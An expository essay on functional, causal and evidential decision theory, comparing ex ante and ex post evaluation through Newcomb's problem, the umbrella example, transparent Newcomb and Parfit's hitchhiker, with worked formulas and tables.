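# Ex ante and ex post evaluation in the claim that functional decision theorists do better

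## The theories in dispute and the claim that one of them does better

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow. Decision theorists largely agree that she should choose the option with the highest expected utility. They disagree about how to calculate it when someone else can foresee her choice, and the disagreement goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick published in 1969. The two dominant positions have been causal decision theory (CDT), on which a rational agent considers what her act would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT), on which she considers what her act would be evidence for.

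Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research non-profit. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) want the agent to think of herself as determining what her decision procedure outputs, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, instead of as picking one physical act. Levinstein and Soares (2020) brought the theory to a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Its defenders argue mainly that agents who follow FDT end up with more utility than agents who follow CDT or EDT. Whether that is true depends a good deal on when one compares their utilities.

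### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A ticket that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails therefore has an expected value of $50. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars as their unit of utility, and write the quantity to maximise as

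EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes and U(oⱼ) is the utility of each. The term P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that outcome oⱼ occurs in the hypothetical case where the agent observes x and does a. Followers of all three theories accept this formula but disagree about the hooked arrow, that is, about how to imagine the hypothetical case. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, described such theories as differing over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

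Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that she would one-box, and has left it empty otherwise. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

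| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the second row is better by $1,000 in each column. One-boxers accept the arithmetic but reply that people who take one box nearly always end up in the left-hand column, and people who take both nearly always end up in the right.

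### Evidential and causal decision theory

An EDT agent reads the hooked arrow as ordinary conditional probability. She supposes that she has learned of her own act and asks what else would then be likely:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

P is her probability distribution, V is the utility of the outcome, E is the expectation, and "argmaxₐ" gives the act a that makes the expression largest. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% confident that box B was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, evidently a slip.) Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

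A CDT agent needs more than a probability distribution. She also needs a graph G whose arrows show what causes what, and she evaluates an act by reaching into the graph and changing it:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The operator do, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act to a, recalculates whatever is causally downstream of it and leaves everything else as it was. No arrow runs from her act to box B, so her probability that the box is full, p, is the same in both hypotheticals. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she usually finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

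On Newcomb's problem alone, then, an EDT agent already does as well as anyone could ask. The traditional objection to EDT is the smoking lesion, which imagines a world where a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time, and smoking itself doesn't cause it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Since smoking is evidence of the lesion, the EDT agent refrains, and gives up $1,000 without improving her health. Gibbard and Harper noticed in 1978 that the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and concluded that no agent could consistently both one-box and smoke. Anyone who wants to do both needs a theory that treats a predictor differently from a lesion.

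The smoking lesion is a weaker objection to EDT than its fame suggests. Some versions of EDT have the agent smoke, though she then also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the lesion problem "badly confused". If everyone around the agent followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deters her would not exist. They rest their case against EDT on other problems, including blackmail, and keep the lesion for its historical importance. It still clearly illustrates the distinction they want a theory to draw.

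### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the predictor from the lesion because the predictor has a model of how the agent reasons. They compare the predictor and the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both compute 6288 + 1048, both display 7336, although neither display causes the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Subjunctive dependence thus relates events that depend on the output of the same function, such as a choice and an accurate forecast of it. Causal dependence is a special case, since what a scribe copies from a calculator's display also depends on the function. Coincidental similarities don't count, because if two calculators both happen to be pink, repainting one would not change the colour of the other. Likewise,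 whether the agent has cancer does not depend on what she decides.

The FDT formula keeps Pearl's operator and applies it at a different place:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) stands for the variable in the agent's model of the world that represents what her decision function returns on these inputs. She can reason about this variable without knowing its value. The graph G now has to show logical connections as well as causal ones.

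In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the variable for the FDT agent's decision function to her act, and another runs to the prediction. When she sets the variable to "one-box", the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. When she sets it to "two-box", the probability becomes 0.01. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. An EDT agent reaches the same figures by a different method, but the two methods give different recommendations in the smoking lesion. There, no arrow runs from the FDT agent's decision function to the cancer, so her chance of cancer is the same in both hypotheticals, and she smokes.

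An obvious objection is that an FDT agent who knows she is a one-boxer is 99% sure that the million is already in the box, so she should take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she cannot imagine herself two-boxing while her decision function still returns "one-box". For her to two-box, the function would have to return something else, and then the predictor, who modelled the function, would probably have left the box empty. She reasons this way without believing that her choice sends a signal back in time.

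A causal decision theorist can fairly ask what justifies the functional decision theorist in drawing an arrow from the function to the prediction, since FDT's advice depends on it. FDT does not yet have a full answer. What a function returns for a given input is a matter of logic, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible, and nobody has a settled account of how to reason about such impossibilities. The FDT formula takes the graph as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such graphs from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They reply that people manage the reasoning well enough in practice when they notice that someone is predicting them. That seems right when the predictor explicitly models the agent, but it is less clear what graph to draw when the prediction rests on looser resemblances.

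### What the agent does with an observation

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent learns nothing about box B before she chooses. In most of the disputed cases she does learn something, and there FDT differs from both older theories in a second respect. The EDT and CDT formulas condition on "Obs = x", so an agent who has seen x updates by ruling out every possibility in which she would have seen something else and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The FDT formula does not condition on the observation, and x appears only inside the name of the variable. The observation determines which of her function's outputs she imagines varying, but it doesn't change her probabilities.

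Whether an agent discards the possibilities that her observations rule out usually makes no practical difference. Suppose she sees a dark sky and wonders whether to take an umbrella. A CDT agent discards the bright days and compares her options on the dark ones. An FDT agent keeps the bright days in the sum, but what she would do under a dark sky changes nothing on a bright day, so those days add the same amount to both options and cancel out. They don't cancel when her response to an observation helps determine whether she makes it, as happens when a predictor arranges what she will see. An FDT agent may then choose an act that is worse for her given what she has seen, because the habit of choosing it makes better observations more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent takes the act that comes out best in her hypotheticals even if she ends up with "low utility in the world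 corresponding to her actual observations".

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had already proposed a close relative, updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent chooses using her prior, the probabilities she held before the observation, and never updates them. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formally sets out a revised version, in which she first finds the policy (a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make) with the highest expected utility, then looks up the act it assigns to the observation she has made.

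The FDT formula above scores single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy. They use the simpler version because it is easier to explain and because, so far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The version they prefer is very close to UDT. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the remaining difference is in how the agent constructs her hypotheticals, which are closer in spirit to EDT's conditional probabilities in UDT and to CDT's graphs in FDT.

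### The claim

The CDT agent calculates that two-boxing is better by $1,000, and the FDT agent calculates that one-boxing is better by $979,000. Neither figure will persuade someone who rejects the hypotheticals used to calculate it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the argument that two-boxing is better in both columns of the table. That argument holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, but one could just as well hold fixed the link between prediction and act. They therefore prefer to compare theories by how well their followers do.

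They write that FDT "maximizes agents' utility more reliably than CDT or EDT". They limit the claim to problems they call fair, roughly those in which the outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory they use. They define utility achieved as the average an agent could expect if she faced the same problem repeatedly. On that measure, the FDT and EDT agents each get $990,000 in Newcomb's problem, and the CDT agent gets $11,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced an early version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, states that FDT beats all earlier theories in every case considered. That is an overstatement if Newcomb's problem is among the cases, because FDT only ties with EDT there. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, argues that the claim reflects a broader thesis, that one should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the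 agent.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors in this field often declare one theory better than another without defining what it is to perform well. This is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, who do say what they are averaging, though they concede that they do not know, at a formal level, "what optimality consists in". Sjölander measures a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker installed it in a whole population. In Newcomb's problem, let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when a one-boxing theory is replaced with a two-boxing one. The two-boxing theory scores higher exactly when Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both sorts of agent, Δ is 0.98, and one-boxers average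 the familiar $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, which installing a theory would not change, Δ is zero and two-boxers average $1,000 more.

The verdict depends on whether the theory is in place early enough, and in the right part of the agent, for the predictor to detect it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same point about commitments. If the prediction is based on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT gives her no reason to commit to one-boxing after she is born.

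The difficulty is sharper if the agent can see into box B before she chooses. If the predictor fills box B only for agents it expects to leave box A behind even after looking, agents with that disposition mostly end up richer than the rest. But among agents who already see a full box, those who take both boxes end up richer. "More utility" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether to compare agents from before they look or from after.

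## Evaluating before and after the observation

The same decision tree, a diagram that sets out in order what may happen and what the agent may do, can be used to compare agents before or after they make an observation. The lecture slides *Decision Networks* give numbers for the umbrella case. The probability of sun is 0.7 and the probability of rain is 0.3. The agent hears a good or bad forecast, then takes her umbrella or leaves it at home. Leaving it is worth 100 to her in the sun and 0 in the rain, while taking it is worth 20 in the sun and 70 in the rain. The forecast is bad with probability 0.41. The probability of rain is 0.66 after a bad forecast and 0.05 after a good one.

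### Three standpoints on one tree

Before she hears the forecast, the agent assigns a prior probability P(s, x) to each combination of weather s and forecast x. A policy π assigns an act π(x) to each forecast, so with two forecasts and two acts she has four policies. *Lecture 17 on Decision Network 2* (Gao, 2021) solves a version with three forecasts by listing all eight policies and choosing the best. Let u(s, a) be the payoff of act a in weather s.

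An agent who evaluates *ex ante* scores whole policies with the prior:

EU(π) = Σₛ Σₓ P(s, x) · u(s, π(x))

An agent who evaluates *ex post* waits for the forecast, updates on it, and scores the acts still open to her:

EU(a | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · u(s, a)

*Full-information* evaluation needs no probabilities. An act scores u(s*, a), where s* is the weather that in fact occurs.

The four policies have these ex ante scores:

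| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella only after a bad forecast | 77.8 |
| Always leave it | 70.0 |
| Always take it | 35.0 |
| Take it only after a good forecast | 27.2 |

Ex post, an agent who has heard a bad forecast finds that taking the umbrella is worth 0.34 × 20 + 0.66 × 70 = 53 and leaving it is worth 34. After a good forecast, leaving it is worth 95 and taking it is worth 22.5. She therefore takes the umbrella after a bad forecast and leaves it after a good one, as in the best policy in the table.

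Full-information evaluation can give a different verdict. If the sun comes out after a bad forecast, she would have done better to leave the umbrella at home, which is worth 100 rather than 20, though she made no mistake. Suppose she also owns a raincoat worth 60 to her in any weather. After a bad forecast, the raincoat is her best choice ex post, since the expected value of the umbrella is 53 and that of taking nothing is 34. Yet she knows it is not the best choice under full information, because taking nothing is better in the sun and the umbrella is better in the rain. An uncertain agent therefore cannot use full-information evaluation as a guide. It coincides with ex post evaluation when her observation removes all the relevant uncertainty, as when she can see into both of Newcomb's boxes.

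Economists often use "interim" for evaluation after the agent's observation but before all the facts are known, and keep "ex post" for evaluation with full information. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses Robert Aumann and colleagues' terms *planning-optimal* and *action-optimal* for a closely related contrast. Cooper and colleagues explain the ex ante perspective as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point. That point can be hypothetical, so she need not have drawn up a policy beforehand.

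### When, what and how

People who disagree about FDT may be disagreeing about when to evaluate, what to evaluate, or how to link the agent's options to the rest of the world. They often conflate these questions.

The thing evaluated may be an act, a policy or a disposition. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls it the "evaluative focal point", a term from moral philosophy. He complains that he could not tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares meant to assess acts, agents, characters, decision procedures or the outputs of decision procedures. A theory can also assess one thing by way of another. A rule-consequentialist calls an act right because the best set of rules requires it, and an FDT agent may similarly defend an act as part of the best policy. Dispositions differ from policies because other people may be able to detect them. If two agents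 now follow the same policy but one adopted it this morning, a predictor who examined them both last year will have made different forecasts about them.

The link between options and outcomes is the hooked arrow of the previous section, which may be evidential, causal or functional. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate this choice from the choice of when to evaluate. They add to the graph a variable for the agent's decision rule, which determines her act and on which a predictor's forecast can depend. They call a theory updateful if its follower scores her act and conditions on what she has observed:

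E(V | Act = a, Obs = x) or E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

They call it updateless if she scores her decision rule and does not condition on the observation:

E(V | π) or E(V | do(π))

In each pair, the version without *do* is evidential. The version with *do* is causal, or functional if the graph also shows logical connections. Combining these three types with the two standpoints, before and after the observation, gives six theories.

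MacDermott and colleagues compare the six on three problems: the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the version in which the agent can see into box B, and the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and an opponent running the same source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

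| Theory | Evaluates | Link | Newcomb | Box B visible | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | ex post | evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | ex post | causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | ex post | functional | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | ex ante | evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | ex ante | causal | one box | one box | defect |
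| FDT | ex ante | functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

When the agent can see into box B, all three ex post theories have her take both boxes and all three ex ante theories have her take one. FDT's distinctive link makes no difference there, so an FDT agent one-boxes only because she does not update. In the twin dilemma, the choice depends on the link, whether the evaluation is ex ante or ex post. An updateless CDT agent still defects, since changing her own policy does not physically change her twin's.

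Evaluating policies instead of acts is not enough to produce the ex ante verdicts. If the agent has already conditioned on seeing a full box, the best policy, like the best act, is to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore hold that, to act as she would ideally have committed to acting, she must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on the observation. They found it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who does condition would choose differently by evaluating policies instead of acts. So whether she evaluates acts or policies mostly matters once she has chosen to evaluate ex ante.

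The table also weakens part of the case for FDT in particular, because followers of other theories can also have any advantage that the FDT agent gets from not updating. An updateless EDT agent matches the FDT agent in all three columns, and she needs only probabilities, not the graph of logical connections that FDT requires and still lacks. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It seems to differ from FDT only on doubtful problems such as the smoking lesion.

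### Why the standpoints usually agree

In the umbrella case the best policy and the best acts coincided, and this was no accident of the numbers. Let P_π(x) be the prior probability that the agent observes x if she follows policy π, and let v(x, π) be her expected payoff, given that she has observed x, if she follows π. Averaging over the observations gives the ex ante value of any policy:

EU(π) = Σₓ P_π(x) · v(x, π)

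Now suppose that the chance of each observation is the same whatever her policy, so that P_π(x) is simply P(x). Suppose also that the payoff after x depends only on what she does after x, so that v(x, π) is v(x, π(x)). Finally, suppose that she forgets nothing, so that she can always respond differently to situations that she could once tell apart. The formula becomes

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · v(x, π(x))

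The act she would do after x now appears in only one term of the sum. She can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, and v(x, a) is the ex post score of act a. So a policy that picks the best act after every observation has the highest ex ante value.

The converse holds for every observation with positive probability. If a policy assigns to x an act that is worse ex post than another by d, then switching to the better act raises the policy's ex ante value by P(x) · d, so the policy was not the best. In the umbrella case, an agent who always leaves the umbrella would gain 53 − 34 = 19 by taking it after a bad forecast. Multiplying this by 0.41, the probability of a bad forecast, gives 7.8, the difference between the top two rows of the policy table. If x has probability zero, its term is zero whatever she does, so ex ante evaluation does not rank the acts available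 to her after x.

If she chooses several times in a row, she can start with the last choice, treat the value of the best act there as a payoff, and work backwards to the first. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) state the result for trees of this kind in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A strategy is time consistent if, at every point the agent actually reaches, no other plan for the remainder would give her a higher expected payoff. An agent has perfect recall if she remembers, in order, the information she has had and what she has done. If she has perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. Their trees contain no predictor. Chance moves with fixed probabilities, and each payoff belongs to one complete path through the tree, so the other two suppositions hold automatically.

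Statisticians use the same reasoning to find the estimation rule with the lowest expected loss overall. For each possible set of data, they choose the estimate with the lowest expected loss given those data. Breuel derives a classification rule this way in *Review of Bayesian Decision Theory*, and the reference page *Bayesian decision theory* traces the general result to Abraham Wald and David Blackwell, among others. This reasoning from each case to the whole also resembles Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that an option is better overall if it is better whether or not some event occurs. In *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) ask what preferences an agent must have for all her consistent plans to be optimal ex ante. An agent who maximises expected utility has suitable preferences, because expected utility is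 a sum.

### Where the agreement breaks down

Each supposition can fail, and each failure lets the two standpoints come apart:

- The policy affects what the agent observes, as when a predictor fills a visible box only for people who would leave the other one behind.
- The payoff depends on what she would do after a different observation, as when a stranger rewards her after heads only if she would have paid him after tails.
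- She forgets, so that one choice has to serve in situations she could once tell apart.

The proof indicates what goes wrong in the first two cases. Suppose an agent changes her act after observation x and leaves the rest of her policy alone. Ordinarily this changes the ex ante value by P(x) times the ex post difference between the two acts, so both standpoints favour the same act. But if the change also affects the probabilities of other observations, or the payoffs after them, those effects count towards the ex ante value too and may outweigh the gain. For example, an agent who takes both boxes when she sees that box B is full gains $1,000 each time, but because she has this policy, she almost never finds it full.

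When an agent forgets, ex ante and ex post evaluations can disagree even though nobody predicts anything. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives an example in which a player who picks the best act at each point separately can end up with a strategy worth 2, although the best plan is worth almost 2.5. Piccione and Rubinstein found that an optimal plan may stop looking optimal once the agent begins to carry it out, and that a plan she never has reason to revise may not be optimal. Battigalli (1997) remarks of their work that this can happen even though the agent's preferences over outcomes never change.

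In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing about box B, and whether her evaluations before and after the prediction can disagree depends on whether the link between policy and payoff is evidential or causal. To an EDT agent, the payoff depends only on her act, so one-boxing scores the same before and after the prediction. To a CDT agent, adopting a one-boxing policy before the predictor examines her would cause the predictor to fill the box, but adopting it afterwards would not. Her payoff therefore depends on both her act and the policy she had when the predictor examined her, so her two evaluations disagree.

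An ex ante verdict is therefore incomplete until we specify whether the link between policy and outcome is causal or evidential and, if it is causal, the time of evaluation. Cooper and colleagues specify that they mean ex ante optimality in the evidential sense, so they can call one-boxing the ex ante optimal policy without also specifying a time.

### The hummus sandwich and Demski's criterion

Yudkowsky and Soares do not explicitly say that they score policies by the prior. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, explained in comments on a draft of MacAskill's essay that FDT is supposed to do well in terms of expected utility "with respect to the prior for the decision problem under consideration". MacAskill found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never mentions this criterion. He also thought the criterion was plainly wrong, and gave an example.

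He is choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both and has evidence that he prefers hummus. He argues that avocado is the best choice by his prior, and that FDT as he understands it gives the same answer. But he should obviously choose the hummus.

Demski replies that the criterion applies to policies, and policies are functions of information. Liking hummus and liking avocado are separate information states, so a policy can assign a different sandwich to each. Suppose the prior probability that he prefers avocado is 0.7, tasting both will show which he prefers, and the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other 4. Always taking avocado has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and always taking hummus has an expected value of 5.8. Taking whichever he turns out to prefer is worth 10, so it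 is the best policy by the prior. If he tastes both and prefers the hummus, this policy has him take the hummus.

The FDT formula of the previous section gives the same answer, contrary to MacAskill's reading. In the 30% of cases where the agent likes hummus, he gets 10 if his output after tasting both and liking hummus is "hummus", and 4 if it is "avocado". The other 70% of cases cancel out, as the bright days did for the umbrella. His tasting does not depend on his policy, no payoff depends on what he would do after a different tasting, and he forgets nothing, so the agreement result applies and the two standpoints must give the same answer.

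The example therefore fails as an objection to ex ante evaluation, with one qualification. Demski's reply works only if the prior gives some probability to liking hummus. If MacAskill had been certain beforehand that he preferred avocado, every act after the surprising taste would be equally good by the prior. A defender of the criterion could still permit the hummus, but could not say why it is better. This problem is bigger in practice than in a small decision tree where every branch has a probability, because people often encounter things they had not thought of.

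Demski states the criterion most directly for updateless decision theory (UDT), which he regards as a more concrete illustration of FDT's aim. UDT gets the most utility in the sense that it gets "the highest expected value with respect to its own prior". He claims that UDT is optimal in this sense for decision trees with a single agent, but concedes that this covers neither problems with several agents nor uncertainty about logic. He says the criterion is missing from the FDT paper because the paper concentrated on cases in which uncertainty about logic makes "expected utility according to the prior" itself unclear.

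The criterion is clear, but it makes the claim of superiority nearly true by definition. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest score under her prior, so no agent with the same prior and the same link can score higher. A CDT agent can equally say that no act scores higher than hers on the causal calculation she makes after the observation. MacAskill similarly writes that the theories disagree about what "expected utility" means, and that each does better on its own understanding of it. A reason for preferring one standpoint therefore has to come from something other than these scores.

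The two sides also need different information before they can discuss a case. Demski holds that every decision problem should be stated with a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. The construction supplies the prior. Imagine an agent who can see $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B. In one construction, an accurate predictor fills box B only for people who would leave box A behind. In another, a clerk fills boxes at random. If she evaluates ex ante, with an evidential or functional link, she leaves the $1,000 in the predictor's case and takes it in the clerk's. If she evaluates ex post, she takes it in both, because once she can see the money, it no longer matters to her who put it there.

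## Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker from both standpoints

Yudkowsky and Soares credit a variant of Newcomb's problem, which they call the transparent Newcomb problem, to the computer scientist Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes, and box A holds $1,000 as before. The predictor, who is still right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent now sees two full boxes and has to choose. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that Gibbard and Harper discussed the idea before Drescher, using a subject who takes the opaque box first, learns what is in it, and then decides whether to take the thousand as well.

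Under Drescher's rule, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a full box, and this can be forecast even if she will see an empty one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a predictor who forecasts simply whether the participant will take one box or two. Any such forecast will be wrong for someone who takes both boxes when B is full and only box B when it is empty. The calculations below use Drescher's rule because it avoids this problem.

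### Before she looks and after

The agent sees either a full or an empty box B and can take one box or two in each case, so she has four possible policies. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a forum post, lists them and calls the contrary person of the last paragraph a "rebel". The agent has a 99% chance of finding B full if her policy is to leave box A behind when B is full, and a 1% chance otherwise.

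| If B is full | If B is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| B only | both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| B only | B only | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| both | both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| both | B only | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

Leaving box A behind when B is empty costs her $1,000, and the prediction does not depend on it. From here on, a one-boxer takes only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, and a two-boxer always takes both. Ex ante, one-boxing is better by $979,010. This is $10 more than in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudges can see that box B is empty and takes the $1,000 in box A.

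Ex post, the agent has seen that box B is full, so taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000. The predictor's accuracy no longer affects the calculation, whether it is 51% or 99.99%. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and so does an EDT agent, provided she gave two-boxing a nonzero probability beforehand.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the ex ante verdict by calculation, writing q for the probability that the FDT agent takes both boxes when B is empty. One-boxing on a full box is then worth $990,000 + $10q, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99q × $1,000. They print the total for two-boxing as "$110,00 + q · $990", but the first term should be $10,010. They say the correct value of q is 1, which gives the $990,010 and $11,000 in the table.

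The other slip could mislead a reader about the theory itself. The expression they set out to maximise includes the condition OBS = full, as if the agent had updated on seeing the full box. Their calculation ignores this condition, in keeping with their general formula for FDT, and includes the 1% chance that the predictor errs and leaves the box empty. An agent who did update would use the ex post figures and take both boxes, like the updateful FDT agent in MacDermott and colleagues' comparison.

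### Ten thousand agents of each kind

Suppose that 10,000 one-boxers and 10,000 two-boxers each face this predictor once.

| | See a full box | Each takes home | See an empty box | Each takes home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 9,900 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-boxers | 100 | $1,001,000 | 9,900 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among the agents who see a full box, the two-boxers each get $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Among those who see an empty one, the two kinds get the same amount. But the two-boxers end up about $979,000 worse off on average, because only 100 of them see the full box. If the one-boxers also left box A behind when B was empty, they would be $1,000 behind in both groups and still average $990,000. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The results are consistent because the two kinds of agent are distributed differently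 between the groups.

Greene compares the disagreement to a scientist's choice of independent variable. An experimenter who varies acts holds the contents of the boxes fixed and finds that taking the extra box always adds $1,000. An experimenter who varies decision theories gives each agent a theory, lets the predictor respond to it, and finds that agents with a one-boxing theory tend to get the million.

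Two-boxers can also be common among the people who see a full box. Suppose only 1% of 100,000 people are one-boxers. The predictor fills the box for 990 of the 1,000 one-boxers and, by mistake, for 990 of the 99,000 two-boxers. Half the people who see a full box then take both boxes, though the predictor is as accurate as before. The average payoffs of one-boxers and two-boxers are also the same as before, so the ex ante comparison doesn't change.

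### How accurate the predictor must be

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right about an agent, whichever kind she is. The two kinds do equally well on average when

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p

which simplifies to 1,999,000p = 1,000,000, so p is about 0.5003. A predictor who is right more than about 50.03% of the time is good enough to make one-boxing the better policy. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem the corresponding figure is 50.05%, slightly higher because a misjudged one-boxer there goes home with nothing. Cooper and colleagues work that problem at 75% accuracy, where one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. With visible boxes, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing is still worth $251,000.

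A predictor may also be better at recognising one kind of agent than the other. Let f₁ be the chance that a one-boxer sees a full box and f₂ the chance that a two-boxer does. The one-boxer averages 1,000,000f₁ + 1,000(1 − f₁), and the two-boxer averages 1,000,000f₂ + 1,000. The one-boxer is ahead when 999,000f₁ > 1,000,000f₂, that is, when she is more than about 1.001 times as likely as the two-boxer to see a full box.

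Very little predictive skill is therefore enough to make one-boxing the better policy ex ante. If a predictor fills the box for 91% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, one-boxers average $910,090 and two-boxers $901,000. But nine in ten two-boxers get $1,001,000, which is more than any one-boxer gets. The ex ante argument is as valid here as it is with a 99% accurate predictor, but it is much less striking. Part of the appeal of one-boxing in the standard case probably comes from how seldom two-boxers get the million.

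### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure, but a life is at stake. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride into the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Once the agent has arrived in the city, should she pay?

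Ex post, paying is worth −$1,000 and not paying is worth $0. Ex ante, the values of the two policies are

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Don't pay: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

CDT and EDT agents do not pay once they are in the city. They know this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents". Of 10,000 non-payers, 9,900 die, compared with 100 of 10,000 payers. The other 100 non-payers reach the city and are each $1,000 better off than a payer who got there.

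This matters even if the driver has no supernatural gift. In the wiki page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver asks whether the agent has really thought through what she will do, and watches the agent's face as she answers. If the driver is even fairly good at reading faces, being a payer raises the agent's chance of survival, and a small increase may be worth more than $1,000 to her. By the formula above, the agent does better as a payer if that makes her more than about 1.001 times as likely to get the ride.

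### Whether the two problems are equivalent

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise treats an agent who sees two full boxes as being in the same position as one who has reached town. The numbers support the claim. Add $1,001,000 to every outcome in the hitchhiker problem:

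| In the desert | Value | Value + $1,001,000 | At the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | B is full, takes B only |
| Reaches the city and doesn't pay | $0 | $1,001,000 | B is full, takes both |
| Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | B is empty, takes both |

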